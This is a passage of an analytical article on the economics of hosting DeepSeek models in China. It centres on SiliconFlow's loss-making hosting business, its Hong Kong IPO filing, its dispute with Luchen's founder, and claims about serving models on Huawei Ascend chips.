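Yuan's figure of 10 million yuan is reasonable for a mixture of the two models, but only if the software is about as good as DeepSeek's. LMSYS measured older methods as 5.2 times slower than expert parallelism. At that slower speed, even servers full of R1 requests would earn less than 5 million yuan, and they would have to be busy three fifths to four fifths of the time to cover the rent.

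That is difficult for a small host, because demand falls at night while the rent on its machines stays the same. DeepSeek can use its idle chips for research, but a start-up that only sells tokens has to find customers who need work done when demand is low, or pay for idle machines.

### Why others thought hosting would lose money

The best-known critic of the business was You Yang, the founder of Luchen Technology, a Chinese company that also hosted models. Luchen launched an R1 service on Huawei chips in early February 2025, and on 1 March gave users a week's notice that the service would close. Insiders blamed high costs, according to TechNode's *Luchen Technology becomes first to drop DeepSeek API over cost concerns* (2025). You Yang said that the real cost was far above the theoretical one. Unwire.hk (2025) reported that DeepSeek's supporters attacked him online until he deleted his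 remarks and apologised.

You also attacked SiliconFlow directly in an essay titled, roughly, "The SiliconFlow that cheats people". 渚's investigation for Sina Finance, *硅基流动港股IPO* (2026), describes his complaints about the company's vouchers and its publicity over Chinese chips. Yuan replied on WeChat that Luchen had copied SiliconFlow's work and that he had kept quiet to avoid embarrassing Luchen. You deleted the essay after investors and other intermediaries stepped in. Both men had products to defend, and their accusations don't settle whether hosting can be profitable.

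DeepSeek's accounts seemed to contradict You. At the beginning of March, the company published a margin of 545 percent, which it calculated by comparing a day's computing cost of $87,072 with a theoretical income of about $562,000. As a share of income, the usual way to state a margin, the profit would be about 84 percent.

DeepSeek calculated that income as if it had charged R1's full price for every token. The company actually earned much less, as it acknowledged, because V3 was cheaper, DeepSeek offered discounts at quiet times, and people used its app and website for free. Its cost figure included only the rental value of the chips, not salaries or training. The calculation is good evidence that DeepSeek could produce tokens very cheaply on more than 200 busy servers. Luchen had neither DeepSeek's software nor its traffic, so both DeepSeek and You Yang could be right about their own costs.

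In May 2026, Liang reportedly told investors that he set prices to leave other hosts no profit. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026) contains extracts from a transcript of the meeting. In them, Liang says DeepSeek charges enough to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months. He argues that other hosts have higher costs and can't make money at that price, so giving the models away doesn't reduce DeepSeek's income. If DeepSeek sought a hundredfold profit, other hosts could undercut it.

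This argument has a gap. AI servers normally last several years, so a host that runs them equally well can profit comfortably at a price that pays for them in ten months. Liang must be assuming that other hosts' costs are several times higher than DeepSeek's. That was plausible in early 2025, but engineers have since published much better software for running DeepSeek's models. Liang also had a reason to exaggerate, because investors in a company that gives away its main product naturally worry about competitors selling it.

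The transcript is probably genuine. 李 and 温 wrote that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed it. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, noted that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. But their sources said DeepSeek had suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by reports of his comments.

### What SiliconFlow's accounts show

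SiliconFlow applied on 30 June 2026 to list its shares in Hong Kong, and the accounts in its application are the best available test of Yuan's argument. Amounts in this table are in millions of yuan.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 7.3 | 55.3 |
| Revenue from hosting models | 1.1 | 29.3 |
| Cost of sales | 4.5 | 68.6 |
| Gross margin | 39.4% | −24.0% |
| Net loss | 81.9 | 345 |

For every yuan of sales in 2025, SiliconFlow spent 1.24 yuan on computing and other direct costs. According to 王's summary in *中国最大的独立生态词元供应商硅基流动递表港交所*, the company explained that it had rented a large amount of computing capacity ahead of demand and that use of this capacity was still growing. This is the danger in Yuan's example, where a host pays for machines before it has enough work for them.

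The overall margin also combines two very different businesses. SiliconFlow installed its software, which used the engine Yuan had refused to open-source, on customers' own hardware at a gross margin of 82.5 percent. Hosting had a margin of −119 percent, so its revenue covered only 46 percent of its direct costs. With the rents and prices in Yuan's example, a host would get that result if paid work kept its servers only about 14 to 18 percent busy. This estimate is rough because SiliconFlow's real prices and costs differed from the example, but the company was clearly a long way from breaking even on hosting.

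The servers may have been busier than that, but with work that brought in little or no money. If SiliconFlow averaged 100 billion tokens a day in 2025, it earned only about 0.80 yuan per million tokens from hosting, less than its launch price for reading text with V3, let alone for writing with R1. Free vouchers must explain some of this, and cheaper models presumably explain much of the rest. You Yang had a point about the vouchers, on which SiliconFlow recorded spending 54.2 million yuan, almost as much as its entire revenue. It counted this as marketing, so including it would have made the hosting loss even larger.

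经济参考报's *硅基流动背负亏损冲刺港股IPO* (2026) put SiliconFlow's direct computing costs at 59.6 million yuan for the year. That is about 5 million a month, close to the rent for the 80 servers that Yuan had thought too risky in January. The company eventually took a similar risk, but by then it was competing with much larger hosts.

Most of the net loss came from elsewhere. Research and development cost 209 million yuan, nearly four times revenue. Excluding share-based pay and other non-cash items, the loss was 187 million yuan. A young company can reasonably spend more on research than it earns, but it can't keep selling tokens for less than half their cost.

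### Will the listing go ahead?

Investors have continued to back Yuan. His company's valuation rose from 985 million yuan in the round it announced in February 2025 to 7.74 billion in June 2026, about 140 times its 2025 revenue. In September it raised another 800 to 900 million yuan, bringing the year's total to nearly 2.9 billion, according to 财新网's *模型服务商硅基流动完成近9亿元新融资 年内累计融资近29亿元* (2026). 经济参考报 had calculated that the company had enough cash at the end of 2025 to last about 18 months. The new money extends that considerably, though spending has probably risen too.

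Business showed signs of improving in 2026. SiliconFlow's overseas revenue passed $1 million a month, 王 reported, which is more than the company's average monthly revenue from all customers in 2025. But prices have fallen over the longer term, which works against hosts. 渚 cited an estimate that the average price of using a Chinese model had fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023. In June 2026, DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4 Pro model to a quarter of what it had been. Accounts for 2026 would show whether higher traffic has outweighed lower prices.

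SiliconFlow's publicity is a poor substitute for those accounts. 渚 found that the company had advertised more than tenfold revenue growth for 2025, while the application showed revenue at about 7.5 times the previous year's. The company also advertised overseas revenue of several million dollars in a single month, but its overseas revenue for all of 2025 was 2.06 million yuan, or roughly $300,000. The monthly figure may refer to 2026, but it would still be well above the $1 million mark that 王 reported.

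SiliconFlow had not completed the listing by the beginning of November 2026. China's securities regulator received its papers on 19 October and still showed their status as "received" at the end of the month, according to 东方财富网's *硅基流动赴港IPO备案申请状态显示为“已接收” 拟冲刺“AI Token工厂第一股”* (2026). That status means the regulator had begun processing the filing, not that it had approved it. Shortly before SiliconFlow applied, some investors gave up the right to make it buy back their shares, but they regain that right if the listing falls through. The company valued this obligation at 499 million yuan at the end of 2025.

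### Did the Huawei launch show that China could do without Nvidia?

The Ascend service launched on 1 February 2025 with the claim that it matched models running on the world's high-end chips. 新华财经's *硅基流动香港上市申请获证监会备案* (2026) still repeated a version of this claim in October 2026, saying that users got an experience and value for money comparable with the best international chips, but it gave no measurements. Luchen had made much the same claim about its own Ascend service, which it closed within a month.

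Yuan later reported a dozens-fold rise in output, which makes the claim hard to accept for output per chip. The February service could still have felt fast to each customer, because a chip that serves only a few people can answer them quickly. That would match the "experience" part of the claim, but each answer would have been expensive.

The June 2025 paper by Zuo and colleagues is good evidence that Huawei's chips can run R1 efficiently, but Zuo's team measured a newer system, so the results don't show how the February service performed.

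SiliconFlow now presents the launch as proof that Chinese chips are commercially viable for selling tokens. The hosting losses make that doubtful, though SiliconFlow's published margins combine Huawei's chips with others.

Huawei also owns 4.07 percent of SiliconFlow through its investment arm. In 2025 it sold SiliconFlow 12.6 million yuan's worth of computing capacity and paid it 7.1 million yuan, an eighth of SiliconFlow's revenue, to adapt models to Huawei's chips. SiliconFlow bought a larger amount of capacity, about 20 million yuan's worth, from Alibaba, so it did not depend on Huawei alone.

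Other people drew the larger conclusions about Chinese self-reliance. Caixin's machine-written summary gives a business reason, cost, for SiliconFlow's move from Nvidia to Huawei. AleksandarK went further than Yuan and reported that DeepSeek was running its chat app on Huawei's Ascend 910C, but DeepSeek's own account of its service a month later listed Nvidia H800s. DeepSeek had also trained V3 on H800s, so Yuan's launch could show only that Chinese chips were able to run a model trained on Nvidia chips.

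Liang's reported comments in 2026 concern the harder problem of training. He told investors that computing power was the main gap between China and the United States, and that it accounted for the apparent differences in talent, models and applications. By his estimate, the world's largest model used about 800 billion parameters for each token, while the largest Chinese models used tens of billions. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of that size even if it spent 50 billion yuan, and that it would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 series.

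Liang was more optimistic about Chinese chips than that ratio suggests. He expected China to make the most chips, have the most electricity, and sell AI more cheaply than anyone else. Customers had avoided Chinese chips largely because little software ran on them, and he thought this was changing quickly now that AI could write the code. In April 2026, Gordon reported in Fortune that DeepSeek's newest model had "full support" from Huawei chips.

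If Liang is right, SiliconFlow could rent a wider range of chips at lower prices. But it also earns money by adapting models to Chinese chips, and customers may pay less for that once AI can do most of it.
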